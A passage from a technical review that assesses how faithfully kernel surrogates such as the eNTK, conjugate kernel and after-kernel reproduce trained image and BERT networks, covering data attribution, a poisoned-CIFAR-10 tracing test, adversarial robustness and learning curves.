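|---|---|---|---|
| Full eNTK | N²C²P | – | – |
| Trace NTK | N²CP | 389 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Projected trace NTK | N²CK + NCKP | 1.12 hours | 22 minutes |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | N²K + NKP | 7.4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Projection itself saves less time than these measurements suggest. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the formulas predict that the projected trace NTK needs about a fifth as many multiplications as the exact one, but it ran about 350 times faster. For BERT-base, the formulas predict no saving, because there were only 9,515 training sentences, fewer than the 10,240 numbers in a projected gradient. Most of the speed-up must therefore come from the software. The projected versions used optimised code from Park and colleagues' TRAK project, while Engel and colleagues computed the exact kernel one layer at a time, which they now consider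 a poor choice. They recommend the projected trace NTK when there are few classes, and say the projected pseudo-NTK may be the only practical option when there are many.

### Agreement across eight experiments

For each network, Engel and colleagues fitted a trace NTK surrogate to the true labels of the training set and computed Kendall's tau on the test set. In four of the experiments, they trained 100 small networks to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or CIFAR-10 pictures. Another research group had already trained the three larger CIFAR-10 networks. In the last experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT-base four times on CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

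| Network and data | Networks | Network accuracy (%) | Surrogate minus network (points) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two MNIST classes | 100 | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| Convolutional, two MNIST classes | 100 | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| Convolutional, two CIFAR-10 classes | 100 | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| Convolutional, two Fashion-MNIST classes | 100 | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
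| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 4 | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

Engel and colleagues conclude that tau is consistently high, never falling below 0.70. A tau of 0.70 means that the surrogate and the network order 85% of input pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.88 means that they agree on 94%. This agreement is clearly better than chance, but the surrogates are far from exact copies of the networks.

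The small two-class image networks have a single output, which gives the probability of one fixed class rather than of the correct class. Engel and colleagues used this fixed-class probability when fitting curves from surrogate to network. If they also used it for tau, even unrelated classifiers would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.71 would be weaker evidence than it appears.

Tau also isn't consistently higher for networks closer to the conditions of the wide-network theorems. The fully connected network came closest, with NTK scaling and plain stochastic gradient descent at a small learning rate, but its tau was the second lowest. Its hidden layers had only 100 units, so the theorems didn't guarantee a close match. It was also nearly perfect at its task, which pushes many probabilities close together and makes their order hard to reproduce. Accuracy loss doesn't reliably predict tau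 either, since the Fashion-MNIST surrogates had the highest tau but lost the most accuracy.

### Comparing the kernels

Engel and colleagues compared all six kernels on ResNet18 and BERT-base, again fitting the surrogates to the true labels. "Shared errors" in the table is the misclassification coincidence rate, which is 1 when the surrogate and the network make exactly the same mistakes.

| Kernel | ResNet18: tau | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT-base: tau | BERT-base: shared errors |
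|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| Unnormalized trace NTK | 0.658 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.77 | 0.800 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Conjugate kernel | 0.630 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The trace NTK has the highest tau for both networks, which is why Engel and colleagues call it the most consistent kernel. On ResNet18, it leads the embedding kernel by only 0.008, measured on a single network. Random projection adds only small errors to the trace NTK, yet it lowered tau by 0.039 on ResNet18, so a lead of 0.008 is weak evidence that the trace NTK is better. On BERT-base, its lead over both activation kernels is much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.04 for these three kernels.

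Ranking the kernels by shared errors gives a different order. The embedding kernel comes first on ResNet18. On BERT-base, the conjugate kernel comes first and the trace NTK second to last. When there are only two classes and the surrogate and network have the same error rate e, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − R)/(1 + R) of the inputs, where R is the coincidence rate. BERT-base misclassified 16.6% of the test sentences, and the conjugate-kernel and trace-NTK surrogates were about as accurate. They therefore disagreed with the network on about 1.6% and 6.6% of sentences, respectively.

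The conjugate kernel's surrogate more often gives the same answer as the network, so someone who wants to know why the network called a sentence ungrammatical would have reason to prefer that kernel. The trace NTK's surrogate better reproduces which sentences the network is more or less sure about. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the second measure makes it less clear which kernel is best.

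### Why the conjugate kernel has a low tau

The conjugate kernel's low tau is surprising, because a network is exactly linear in its last-layer activations, and Yeh and colleagues' refit of VGG-16 reproduced the network's outputs almost perfectly from those activations. The activations therefore contain everything needed for a perfect score, so the low tau must come from how the surrogate uses them.

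Part of the answer may be the cosine scaling. If φ(x) is the vector of last-layer activations, a surrogate with the scaled kernel computes

Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) · φ(x) / (‖φ(xᵢ)‖ ‖φ(x)‖) = u · φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, where u = Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖.

The weights wᵢ can compensate for the lengths of the training activations but not for the length of the new input's activations. If u equals the network's last-layer weights for each class, each surrogate logit is the network's logit divided by ‖φ(x)‖, apart from the constant terms. Suppose two inputs have activations that point in the same direction, with lengths 5 and 10, and the network gives them logits of 2 and 4. The network's probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.98, but the scaled surrogate gives both inputs the same probability.

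Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. Scaling can therefore change the order of the probabilities across inputs without changing the predicted classes. This would fit the conjugate kernel's results on BERT-base, where it had the best match in shared errors but one of the two lowest values of tau.

Refitting is the other likely cause. Many different weights can fit the true training labels almost perfectly, and BERT-base itself reached more than 99% accuracy on its training sentences. Fitting the surrogate to those labels therefore need not recover the weights that the network uses.

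Testing the conjugate kernel without scaling would have helped to separate these causes, but Engel and colleagues tested only the scaled version. They tested the trace NTK both ways, and removing the scaling lowered tau from 0.776 to 0.658 on ResNet18 and from 0.809 to about 0.5 on BERT-base. Scaling discards gradient lengths there too, so its benefit must outweigh that loss, perhaps because the weights are easier to fit when all similarities lie in a small range. Tau measures the effects of scaling and fitting as well as the kernel.

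A perfect tau would not make the conjugate kernel the best explanation of the network. Copying the network's last layer and rewriting its weights as a sum over training examples is enough to get a perfect tau, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced the activations. Engel and colleagues prefer the trace NTK partly because of the training images it ranks as most similar to a test image. For example, ResNet18 labelled a picture of a person sitting on the nose of a plane "horse", and the trace NTK matched it with many pictures of people riding horses. The embedding kernel matched a puppy on a pink background mostly with other pink pictures.

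Engel and colleagues suggest that the conjugate kernel loses such detail through neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer activations to become nearly identical within each class late in training. All training images of a class then have almost the same kernel similarity to a given image. These are impressions from selected pictures, and they concede that interpreting them is subjective. For several misclassified images, the closest matches had no obvious theme.

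They also found, unexpectedly, that the pseudo-NTK often selects the same images as the conjugate kernel. Cross-entropy training probably explains this. At each step, the loss gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero across classes, because the gradient for the correct class is equal and opposite to the total for the others. The last layer has one weight vector per class, so the gradient descent updates to these vectors also sum to zero. The sum of the vectors therefore keeps its random starting value, or shrinks toward zero if training includes weight decay. The earlier layers can affect the sum of the logits only through this sum of vectors. As it shrinks, their contribution to the pseudo-NTK shrinks too, leaving the last layer's contribution, which is the conjugate kernel.

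If the two kernels are that similar, their surrogates should have similar scores, but on ResNet18 one has a tau of 0.407 and the other 0.630. Some of this gap may therefore come from the fitting rather than from the information in the kernels.

### Fitting to labels or to the network's outputs

Engel and colleagues repeated the comparison with surrogates fitted to the network's outputs instead of the true labels. Tau fell in almost every case, although fitting to the outputs seems the more natural way to copy a network and should have raised it. They report no value for the unnormalized trace NTK on ResNet18.

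| Kernel | ResNet18: labels | ResNet18: outputs | BERT-base: labels | BERT-base: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.442 | 0.809 | 0.50 |
| Unnormalized trace NTK | 0.658 | – | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Projected trace NTK | 0.737 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| Projected pseudo-NTK | 0.407 | 0.671 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | 0.472 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Conjugate kernel | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

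On ResNet18, the trace NTK fell from first to last among the five kernels with a reported value, while the projected pseudo-NTK rose from last to first. The conjugate kernel hardly changed and ended up close to the pseudo-NTK, as expected if the two kernels are similar. Test accuracy barely reflected these changes, since every output-fitted ResNet18 surrogate with a reported value stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the network.

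The drop must come from the fitting rather than from a limit of the kernels. For a given kernel, the surrogate fitted to labels is also a candidate when fitting to outputs, so the trace NTK could have reached a tau of at least 0.776. Either the fitting procedure failed to find such a surrogate, or it optimized something other than tau. A fit can reproduce the network's outputs on the training images, most of which the network classifies with high confidence, and still order the test images badly.

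Engel and colleagues describe the targets only as the network's output, which more likely means its probabilities or logits than its predicted classes. BERT-base's predicted classes match the true labels on more than 99% of the training sentences, so using them as targets could hardly lower tau from 0.809 to 0.50. Using probabilities or logits would probably also require a different loss function, in which case the experiment changed both the targets and the loss function.

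Engel and colleagues speculate that fitting the surrogate to the labels works better because the surrogate and the network then solve the same optimisation problem. This is plausible, but any other classifier trained on those labels would also be solving that problem. If the explanation is right, part of the tau of 0.776 reflects the task rather than this particular network.

The study doesn't establish which kernel is most faithful for ResNet18, because the order depends on the fitting targets. The evidence on BERT-base is firmer because the exact and projected trace NTK come first under both kinds of fitting. A fairer way to rank the kernels would be to fit each one with several losses and penalty strengths, select its best surrogate on separate validation data, and compare those surrogates.

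### How the attributions are distributed

Engel and colleagues report that, for the trace NTK, the mean attribution of each class always lay between that class's 25th and 75th percentiles. They take this as evidence that no small group of images dominates the attributions, because a few dominant images would have pulled the mean out of this range. For example, if 10 of the 5,000 images in a class contributed 0.5 each and the rest contributed nothing, the mean would be 0.001 and both percentiles would be zero.

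Suppose instead that 5,000 deer pictures contribute 0.001 each on average, for a total of 5, and that the top five contribute 0.004 each. The top five then contribute 0.02 together, or 0.4% of the total.

Showing only the top pictures also hides how contributions cancel. ResNet18 labelled an inflatable boat "frog", and the frog pictures with the highest attributions would not reveal why. In the trace-NTK surrogate, the cat pictures made the largest supporting contribution to any logit, which was to "cat", but pictures of other classes subtracted so much from that logit that "frog" had the largest logit. Engel and colleagues traced some other odd mistakes to the same mechanism, in which high similarity to two classes cancels out and leaves a third class with the largest logit.

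All the unscaled kernels gave a much narrower range between the percentiles than the scaled ones, so how many examples a decision seems to rest on depends on whether the surrogate's kernel is scaled. Engel and colleagues suggest that a surrogate based only on the nearest neighbours might give shorter explanations, but they didn't test one.

### Regression studies that compare errors

In regression, the conjugate kernel does well by a different standard. *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression* (Qadeer, Engel and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a "zeroth-order" approximation to the NTK. Computing the conjugate kernel for two inputs takes no more computation than running the network on both.

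Qadeer and colleagues analysed how well kernel regression recovers smooth functions of one variable from their values at evenly spaced points. Regression on the NTK fits the training points at least as well as regression on the conjugate kernel, because the NTK's features include all the last-layer features that the conjugate kernel uses. Test error depends on how the fit behaves between the training points. If the error only rises or only falls between each pair of neighbouring points, its overall size on a finer test grid is at most √2 times its size on the training grid. Fits from less regular kernels can oscillate between the points, so the kernel's regularity is the main factor in test performance. The conjugate kernel performed only slightly worse than the NTK, and in some cases better, both in this problem and in logistic regression.

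Both kernels were also far more accurate than the networks they came from, which makes them useful for improving a network but less faithful as copies of it. The root mean square difference between two models' outputs is at least the difference between their root mean squared errors on the same data. If a network has an error of 0.10 and its surrogate has an error of 0.02, their outputs differ by at least 0.08. Regression with the conjugate kernel amounts to training the last layer further, so it improves the network rather than explaining the original.

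*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement with the after-kernel. Schwab and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on 1,000 simulated examples, and regression with the after-kernel had a lower test error than the network in every setting. They also tried a version that starts from the network's output and uses the kernel only to correct the remaining errors. It was less accurate than the plain kernel regression, so they call the network's output redundant once the kernel is known, which is true for predicting the data but not for explaining the network.

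A model that starts from the network's output isn't an independent test of the kernel either. That output is built into the model's prediction, so a close match between the two would be weak evidence about the kernel. Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, use such a model to reconstruct, from 248 simulated measurements, a function that describes up and down quarks inside the proton. They take the network's output before training, after 100 passes through the data or after 5,000, and correct it using the eNTK from the same stage. The central prediction improved mostly in the first 100 passes, and further training mainly changed the uncertainty outside the range of the data. The uncertainty estimates are more informative about the kernel because they come from it, and Elmer and colleagues found that they depend on when in training the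 kernel is computed.

Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) avoided this problem in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* by using kernel regression alone. They trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, based on the elements it contains. The table gives the errors against the measured temperatures, in kelvins.

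| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 | 7.20 |
| Regression with the after-kernel | 2.24 | 7.61 |
| Regression with the initial kernel | 21.7 | 31.9 |

Kaplan and colleagues take the similar errors of the network and the after-kernel regression as a sign that the after-kernel encodes much of what the network learned. They don't subtract one set of predictions from the other, which would show how closely the two models agree, but the models' errors limit how far apart the predictions can be. The initial-kernel regression has an error of 31.9 kelvins and the network has an error of 7.20, so their predictions must differ by at least 24.7 kelvins in root mean square, which makes the regression a poor surrogate. For the after-kernel regression, the difference could be anywhere from 0.4 kelvins, which would make it a nearly perfect copy of the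 network, to 14.8 kelvins, which would mean that the two models make errors in opposite directions.

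## Tests on poisoned and adversarial inputs

Agreement on ordinary test data is weak evidence of agreement on other kinds of input. Suppose a network computes f = x₁, its surrogate computes g = x₁ + 10x₂, and x₂ is zero in every test input. The two models agree on the whole test set, but a mark on the input that sets x₂ to 1 raises the surrogate's output by 10 and leaves the network's unchanged. Much smaller changes can also make the models disagree if someone chooses them for that purpose. At the input (0.5, 0), changing each coordinate by at most 0.1 can lower f to 0.4 and g to −0.6, so only the surrogate's output changes sign.

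### A network trained on poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in a training set. In *Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first version of their study, Engel and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 820,000 parameters on a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10. A tenth of the training images carried a small mark and the false label "deer". The network classified nearly every marked image as a deer, whatever it showed. Engel and colleagues then fitted surrogates to the same poisoned data and compared them with the network on clean and marked test images. In the table, "accuracy" is the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points.

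| Kernel | Clean: tau | Clean: accuracy | Marked: tau | Marked: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.643 | +0.45 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Unnormalized trace NTK | 0.344 | +0.87 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.430 | −2.73 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
| Conjugate kernel | 0.552 | −3.50 | 0.454 | −81.25 |
| TracIn | −0.197 | +9.35 | 0.021 | −7.04 |
| TRAK | 0.007 | −72.35 | 0.046 | +0.14 |

The later version of the study adds the projected pseudo-NTK, with a tau of 0.554 on clean images and 0.665 on marked ones. The trace NTK therefore matches the network best on clean images, but the pseudo-NTK does better than the trace NTK on marked ones. Even on clean images, the trace NTK's tau is below 0.70, the lowest value from the eight experiments on unpoisoned data, though the network also differs.

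The differences in tau on marked images are hard to interpret because the network gives "deer" a probability close to 1 for almost all of them. If tau uses that probability, the lack of variation alone could explain the drop from 0.643 to 0.569. The surrogates also shared few of the network's errors, but on marked images the network so rarely predicts a label other than the planted one that any rate of shared errors there would be based on only a few cases.

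The conjugate kernel's surrogate fails more plainly. Its accuracy on marked images is 81.25 points below the network's, which can't exceed 100%, so it classified at most 18.75% of them as deer. Accuracy here must mean agreement with the planted label, because a network that classifies nearly everything as a deer is right about the true class only a tenth of the time, and no surrogate could score 81 points below that. Yet the conjugate kernel has the second-highest tau in the table on these images, so tau alone would suggest that its surrogate copies the network fairly well, even though the surrogate's answer usually differs from the network's.

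A poor fit or a mistake in the computation seems a more likely cause than the kernel itself. The network's last-layer weights produce "deer" on marked images, and the cosine scaling hardly affects which logit is largest. The surrogate also had about 5,000 marked training images to learn from.

TRAK has the opposite problem. Its surrogate is almost as accurate as the network on marked images, but the numbers are consistent with a surrogate that labels every image "deer". If so, the surrogate would be right on 10% of clean test images and 100% of marked ones, and the network's own accuracy would be 82.35% and 99.86%, respectively. Engel and colleagues attribute TRAK's poor results to their use of a single network, since its designers meant it to combine many.

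### Tracing marked images to their source

The same experiment tested whether the attributions could identify the training images responsible for the false answer. For each test image, a vote among the five training images with the highest attributions decided whether to flag it as poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged test images that carry the mark, and recall is the share of marked test images that the vote flags.

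| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Unnormalized trace NTK | 99.99 | 99.97 |
| Embedding kernel | 99.71 | 100.00 |
| TracIn | 99.89 | 99.96 |
| Conjugate kernel | 1.65 | 50.61 |
| TRAK | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Four of the six kernels trace marked images to the responsible training data almost without error, including TracIn and the unnormalized trace NTK, whose surrogates barely track the network's probabilities. TracIn's surrogate has a tau of 0.021 on marked images, so it orders pairs of them no better than chance, and the unnormalized trace NTK's surrogate has a tau of only 0.125. A kernel can therefore find the responsible training data even when its surrogate does not reproduce the network's outputs.

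A surrogate can trace a prediction to the right training images even when it gets the network's output wrong, because tracing depends only on which images contribute most, while the output depends on the sum of all contributions. Suppose five marked training images contribute 0.004 each to the logit for "deer", and the other 49,995 contribute 0.0001 each on average, or about 5 in total. If the surrogate gets that average wrong by 0.0001, its logit is off by about 5, but the five marked images can still rank highest.

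This was also an easy tracing task, because there were thousands of marked images to find and they all shared one conspicuous feature that determined the network's answer by itself. Engel and colleagues note that the test barely distinguishes the four successful kernels. They don't compare the kernels with a search for similar pixels, which might also have found images with the same mark. TracIn also has the advantage of using the test image's label. Success here is weak evidence that a kernel could trace an ordinary mistake, where the cause may be spread over many dissimilar images.

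The conjugate kernel's published precision of 1.65% and recall of 50.61% can't both be right if the test set contains equal numbers of clean and marked images. With that recall, the vote would flag 5,061 of 10,000 marked images, and even if it also flagged all 10,000 clean ones, precision would still be 34%. The figures make sense if they were swapped, because the vote would then have flagged 326 images, 165 of them marked, for a precision of 50.61% and a recall of 1.65%. The conjugate kernel fails the test either way, but if the figures were swapped, it fails by missing almost every marked image rather than by raising thousands of false alarms. That would fit with how rarely its surrogate predicts "deer".

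### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that someone has chosen to make a classifier fail. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the largest change in a logit is approximately

ε Σ |∂f/∂xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If each derivative has a size of 0.02, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the logit by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.57, although no single pixel matters much. Adversarial inputs therefore test whether a surrogate matches the network's slopes as well as its values.

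Engel and colleagues ran this test on networks with three fully connected layers of 100 units, trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1 and 7, which look alike. For each of ten networks, they computed the NTK and used it to train a support vector machine, a classifier that also takes a weighted sum of kernel similarities but chooses the weights to keep the training examples far from the decision boundary. The networks used smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero or undefined. Finding the worst change for the kernel machine requires second derivatives, since the kernel already contains the network's derivatives with respect to its parameters.

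The kernel machines were much more vulnerable than the networks, with errors that grew much faster as the permitted change to the input increased. This difference appeared whether the changes were computed for the model under test, for its counterpart, or for independently trained models.

Adversarial changes computed from a separate network test fidelity better than changes computed for each model, because both models can receive the same images. With two classes, the share of those images on which the models disagree is at least the difference between their error rates. When each model is tested on changes computed for itself, the error rates come from different images. A higher error for the kernel machine then means that it is more sensitive, but doesn't show that the two models disagree about a given image.

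The experiment is limited evidence about the surrogates in the earlier comparisons, because it used support vector machines with the NTK itself, while those surrogates were kGLMs, mostly with cosine-scaled kernels. Engel and colleagues think the weakness probably extends to kGLMs, but they didn't test this. They also let pixel values go outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so some altered inputs were not possible images.

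### Attacks computed from the kernel of a very wide network

A kernel can predict a network's weaknesses much better under lazy training. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) took the formula for an infinitely wide network's output at any time in training and differentiated it with respect to the input. The derivative shows which way to shift each pixel to lower the score of the correct class. Calculating it requires the training data and the architecture but not the trained network.

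Tsilivis and Kempe compared these predictions with real networks that had one hidden layer of 1,000 or 10,000 units and were trained with a small learning rate. The networks learned either to classify the ten MNIST digits or to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output, which the formula leaves out. They report that the gradients of the network and the kernel aligned very strongly throughout training. Input changes computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, eventually to zero.

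Engel and colleagues interpret the same results less favourably. They note that the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes falls during training, and conclude that the infinite-width kernel is not a good surrogate for a network under attack. Both interpretations can be correct, because the similarity can fall and still be high.

The equal loss of accuracy is a coarse measure, so this test could miss considerable differences between the kernel and the network. The attack uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose the kernel gets the sign right for pixels that account for 80% of the sum Σ |∂f/∂xⱼ| and wrong for the rest. Its attack then moves the network's logit 80% − 20% = 60% as far as the network's own attack would. If the network's own attack moves the logit five times as far as needed to change the answer, the kernel's attack moves it three times as far as needed and also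 succeeds.

Tsilivis and Kempe compared the directions of attacks on wide networks and on their infinite-width kernel. Engel and colleagues compared the error rates of narrow networks and of machines built from those networks' own kernels, and found that using the network's own kernel doesn't guarantee a match under attack. They say their experiment also confirms the drift, but they didn't test whether attack directions diverge during training in Tsilivis and Kempe's setting.

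The work of Tsilivis and Kempe does suggest why a kernel machine might be more fragile than its network. They split the kernel regression into one component per eigenvector v of the kernel matrix, with eigenvalue λ:

f⁽ᵛ⁾(x) = (1/λ) K(x, X) v (v · y).

The components add up to the full prediction, and each can serve as a classifier on its own. Those with the largest eigenvalues tended to stay accurate when the pixels changed slightly. Many components with smaller eigenvalues helped classify unaltered images but lost their accuracy under small changes.

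Gradient descent learns the components with small eigenvalues last, so a network whose training stops early has only partly fitted them. A kernel machine whose solver runs to completion may rely on these components more, which would make it more fragile even if it gave nearly the same answers on ordinary images. Engel and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this explanation. Removing the fragile components from a surrogate may not help much. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this on the ten MNIST digits and could not build a kernel classifier that was both accurate and robust.

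### Shifts in the data

Inputs can also change without anyone tampering with them, as when a network is applied to customers or buildings unlike those in its training data. Recent results on kernel surrogates don't necessarily hold in such cases. For example, *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) reports high agreement between kernel models and a ResNet18, but on photographs from the data set the network was built for.

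Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for Californian house prices, which is not a kernel model, was tested under a real shift. It matched the network much less well on the lowest-income homes, although the network's own root mean squared error there was only slightly higher than in the middle of the income range (0.548 against 0.519). On the highest-income homes the network's error rose to 0.927, but the surrogate matched it as closely as before. Monitoring the network's accuracy would therefore have flagged the highest-income homes instead of the lowest-income ones, where the surrogate had become less faithful.

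Eshbaugh concludes that the network's behaviour is highly nonlinear for low-income homes. A simpler possible explanation is that the network's predictions vary less for these homes, which would lower the linearity score even if the surrogate's error stayed the same. Half the variance would lower the score from 0.65 to 0.30, almost exactly the value observed. The surrogate's typical error in predicting the network's output, measured in units of price, would show which explanation is right.

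## Learning curves and the change of the kernel during training

If a network were equivalent to a kernel machine, the two would make the same predictions whenever they were trained on the same data. Their learning curves, which plot test error against the number of training examples, would therefore match. Comparing these curves tests the equivalence without comparing individual outputs. If the curves differ, the models are not equivalent, but two models with the same curve may still make their errors on different inputs.

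### How fast error falls with more data

Test error often follows a power law, L(n) ∝ n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. In the theory that Li and colleagues review, the exponent β for a fixed kernel depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decay and how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured this exponent for a convolutional network, its initial eNTK and the infinite-width NTK of the same architecture. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They trained all three models with NTK scaling, squared loss, and stochastic gradient descent with the same momentum, learning rate and batch size, and stopped each one at its lowest test error. The three models become equivalent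 at infinite width under this setup, so a gap between the network and the kernels can't come from differences in training procedure.

| Model | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial eNTK | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 61% | 26 times as much |
| Network | 0.307 | 49% | 10 times as much |

The last two columns assume a pure power law. Vyas and colleagues fitted A(1/n + α)^β, where the constant α accounts for the limited accuracy of a given network and flattens the curve at large n. The network's error actually fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average exponent of about 0.27. A positive α would lower the kernels' average exponents too, so the network's error still falls faster than theirs.

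Removing the random initial output, one possible source of the disagreement in Liu and colleagues' experiment, barely changed the network's error here, from 4.12% to 4.15% at 64,000 images. The network also had the largest exponent on a second task, deciding whether a digit in a photographed house number is odd or even. The exponents were 0.19 for the initial eNTK, 0.22 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.28 for the network.

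Step size mattered more than the other training choices. The network's exponent stayed between 0.29 and 0.31 when Vyas and colleagues dropped momentum, used the whole training set at each step or trained to convergence. It was 0.333 with three times the learning rate and 0.262 with a tenth of it. With a learning rate 1,000 times smaller, it fell to 0.204, between the exponents of the two kernels. Most of the network's scaling advantage at this width therefore depended on large steps, which the wide-network theorems exclude. Small steps alone may not be enough to turn a network into its kernel machine. On a synthetic task where Vyas and colleagues could reduce the learning rate until the result stopped changing, the network still had a lower error than either kernel.

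With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as its width grew and then rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel, while the error of the initial eNTK fell toward the same value. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where Vyas and colleagues could test widths up to 4,096 channels. It follows from the wide-network theorems, because training with NTK scaling becomes lazier as the width grows and the network gradually loses whatever it gained by learning features. Other scalings need not have this effect. Yang and Hu's μP, for example, preserves feature learning at any width.

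Vyas and colleagues also added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion around the initial parameters, but the resulting model still scaled worse than the network. A small correction to the initial kernel is therefore unlikely to make it an adequate model of how such networks learn.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

The initial kernel can still predict which tasks are hard for a network. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 images with the sign of one eigenfunction of the initial eNTK. A kernel method learns an eigenfunction more easily when its eigenvalue is larger. The networks likewise became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell, and a ResNet18 needed more training steps and its parameters moved further.

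The tasks had the same order of difficulty for the networks and their linearizations, but the accuracies differed. On the eigenfunction tasks, the linearized networks were much more accurate than the real ones. On a second set of tasks, in which a flat boundary in the input space separated the two classes, the order was again the same for convolutional networks and their linearizations, but the real networks were far more accurate. The initial kernel can therefore help predict which of two tasks will need more data, even when it is a poor surrogate for the network trained on either.

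The gap between a network and its linearization also depends on the amount of training data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into its first five classes and its last five, some networks did much better than their linearizations, but mostly with large training sets. With few examples, a network can fit its data without moving far from its initial parameters, and the linearization stays accurate near them. This is consistent with the learning curves of Vyas and colleagues, which drift apart as the data grow. A close match on a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence about a network trained on 50,000.

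### Kernels taken after training

The after-kernel, named by Long (2021) in *Properties of the After Kernel*, does much better. Long trained small convolutional and fully connected networks to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s or 5s from 6s, and convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs. At several points in training, he computed the eNTK and used it in a hard-margin support vector machine, which allows no errors on the training examples. For fully connected networks on digits and convolutional networks on cats and dogs, a few passes through the data produced a kernel far better than the initial one. For convolutional networks on digits, the initial kernel was already good.

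For much of training, the support vector machine also had a lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, but the network eventually caught up. Lyu and Li's theorem gives a reason to expect this in homogeneous networks, because very long training leads them toward a sum over the examples nearest the decision boundary, the same form as a hard-margin support vector machine. For a range of data sizes n, Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, computed its after-kernel and fitted that kernel to the same images. The kernel's learning curve was almost the same as the network's.

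Part of this accuracy comes from the network's training, which has already put the labels into the features. Suppose, as an extreme case, that training reduced the tangent features of every image to a single number, 1 if the network classifies the image as a dog and −1 if it classifies it as a horse. The kernel would then equal 1 for two images in the same predicted class and −1 for two in different classes. A single labelled dog would be enough to fit a classifier that reproduces all the network's answers, including the wrong ones, even though the network needed thousands of examples to learn them.

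Such a kernel would have perfect output fidelity but would be useless for data attribution. Every training dog would be equally similar to a new dog, so the surrogate could not single out any of them. A surrogate built from an after-kernel can therefore be highly accurate and still give an uninformative explanation. Its attributions are useful only if the similarities within a class carry some information.

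Vyas and colleagues showed that an after-kernel's accuracy depends partly on the data used to train the network. They trained networks on 500 to 1,024,000 images but fitted each after-kernel to only 500. The after-kernel's error kept falling as the network's training set grew. Since every fit used 500 images, the improvement must have come from the features. In another test, they fitted the after-kernel of a network trained on n images to n new images, and the learning curve hardly changed. If the new labels had helped as much as training the network on n more images, the error should have been about 19% lower, because doubling the data at an exponent of 0.307 leaves 81% of the error.

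The error of an after-kernel from a fixed training set also falls slowly when the kernel is fitted to more data. The exponent was 0.103 for a kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images and 0.097 for one from a network trained on 64,000, so ten times the data would leave about 80% of the error. The initial kernel had a higher exponent, 0.185. A lower exponent does not imply a less accurate kernel, since the kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000. The curves are probably flat because the features already contain most of what further labels could add.

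Vyas and colleagues conclude that no after-kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed amount of data accounts for the network's learning curve, because the features keep improving as the training set grows. This is a serious problem for a theory of learning that relies on one fixed kernel, but less serious for a surrogate that explains a single trained network, which needs only that network's kernel.

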